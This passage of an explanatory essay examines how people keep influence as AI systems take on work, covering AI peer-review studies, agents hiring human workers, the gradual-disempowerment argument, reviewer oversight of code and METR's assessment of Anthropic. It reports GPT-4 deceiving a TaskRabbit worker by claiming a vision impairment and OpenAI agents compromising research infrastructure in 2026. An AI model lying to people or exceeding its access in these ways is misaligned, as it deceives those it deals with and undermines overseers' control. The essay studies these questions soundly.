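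*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared what people and AI systems notice in scientific peer review, asking 45 scientists to judge reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4 per cent of the time, and a human and an AI did so 5.1 per cent of the time, so replacing one person with an AI hardly reduced the variety of a panel's criticisms. But two AI reviewers did so 20.9 per cent of the time. Three AI reviewers covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel picked out, but made only about 46 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms.

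This is some of the better evidence for keeping people among the reviewers, because it measures the overlap that limits what copies of a model can catch in each other's work. It doesn't show that a mixed panel makes better decisions about which papers to accept, since that would require following up on the papers.

People may also ignore what the AI contributes. The AI conference AAAI placed AI reviews beside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 53.9 per cent of respondents called the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8 per cent said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. About half thought it had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. People kept the decision and, by their own account, made it much as they would have without the AI. This protects the result from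 the AI's mistakes but loses most of the benefit of the correct points that only the AI raised.

### People hired by agents

In the contractor position, the system sets a task and a person carries it out. The early examples are small experiments. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes a test before the model's release in 2023 in which it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers operated parts of the process for the model, so the test showed that it could write a convincing request, but not that it could hire someone on its own. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), Claude managed a small shop in the company's office and could email staff at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, to have them restock the shelves for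 an hourly fee. The staff had already agreed to take part, so Claude did not have to find or choose its workers.

Websites such as RentAHuman, which opened in 2026, now offer to connect agents with people for hire. The number of registered users is a sign of how many people are curious or want work, but not a good measure of demand. A hypothetical site might have 100,000 registered people, 1,000 advertised tasks and 300 completed ones. If people had typed the instructions for 250 of the completed tasks, agents would have decided to hire somebody only 50 times. The number of hires decided by agents is what matters for the future that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which agent networks set their own objectives. There isn't yet good public evidence that this number is large anywhere.

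A milder version of the contractor position is already routine. In 21 per cent of the cases where Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to get diagnostic information or test results. The user presumably ran a test or looked something up and reported back. She had set the overall goal, so she was still in charge of the work, but for a few minutes the agent's request determined what she did. An approver or observer might spend much of a day on such tasks without anyone describing that as her job.

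### Authority without influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Companies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people can vote, sue and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore people for long. If AI does this work more cheaply, competition will push each institution to rely on people less. People may keep all their formal rights, but institutions will have less reason to respond when they use them. Losing influence in one area can also lead people to lose it in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their profits to influence the law.

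Critics reply that people can have influence without working, as many retired people and shareholders do, and that someone who owns AI systems that follow instructions can use them to pursue her interests. AI could also help people supervise institutions that are now too complicated for them, and voters who notice that they are losing influence can change the rules. A defender of the argument can answer that the state has to enforce property and voting rights, and that it is one of the institutions that would need people less. The dispute is partly about whether people would act in time, which can't be settled by measuring today's systems.

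The software company that He and colleagues studied comes closest to showing the process inside one organisation. People still approve most changes, but the share of changes with a human comment has nearly halved. An approval without comment carries the same formal authority as any other, but a reviewer's influence is the difference they make to the result. A manager could measure that influence by adding a few known faults to the changes in a copy of the system, where they can do no harm, and counting how many the human reviewers stop. Without such a test, a low rate of comments could mean that reviewers have lost influence or that most of the code is fine.

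People can keep their influence while making only a small share of the decisions. The head of a large company sees very few of its decisions, but her staff make the others with her likely reaction in mind, and she can replace them. Sumner examined little of the new Bun code directly, yet the project followed his rules and ended with the result he wanted. The argument's specific prediction is that institutions will stop responding when people object.

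After OpenAI's agents compromised research infrastructure in July 2026, people shut down the service used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. These decisions took effect immediately. On 7 August the company imposed further restrictions on its Astra model because it might be able to carry out cyberattacks. In the following week, the computing power used for training and experimentation on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. People had restricted the model they were worried about, but the total amount of training and experimentation hardly changed.

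In this case, the critics are right that the restriction was meant to apply only to Astra and that it worked. Defenders of the argument are also right that researchers quickly found another use for the computing power. This suggests that slowing AI development as a whole will require limiting total computing power, because researchers kept from using the machines for one model have every reason to use them for something else.

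All of these people work inside the companies. The public and governments also have formal legal authority over the companies, but they depend on what the companies tell them. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work on research probably caused most of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's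 early-warning threshold.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the removal means that a legislator who wants to know how much of the research still depends on people has to rely on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the removed evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.
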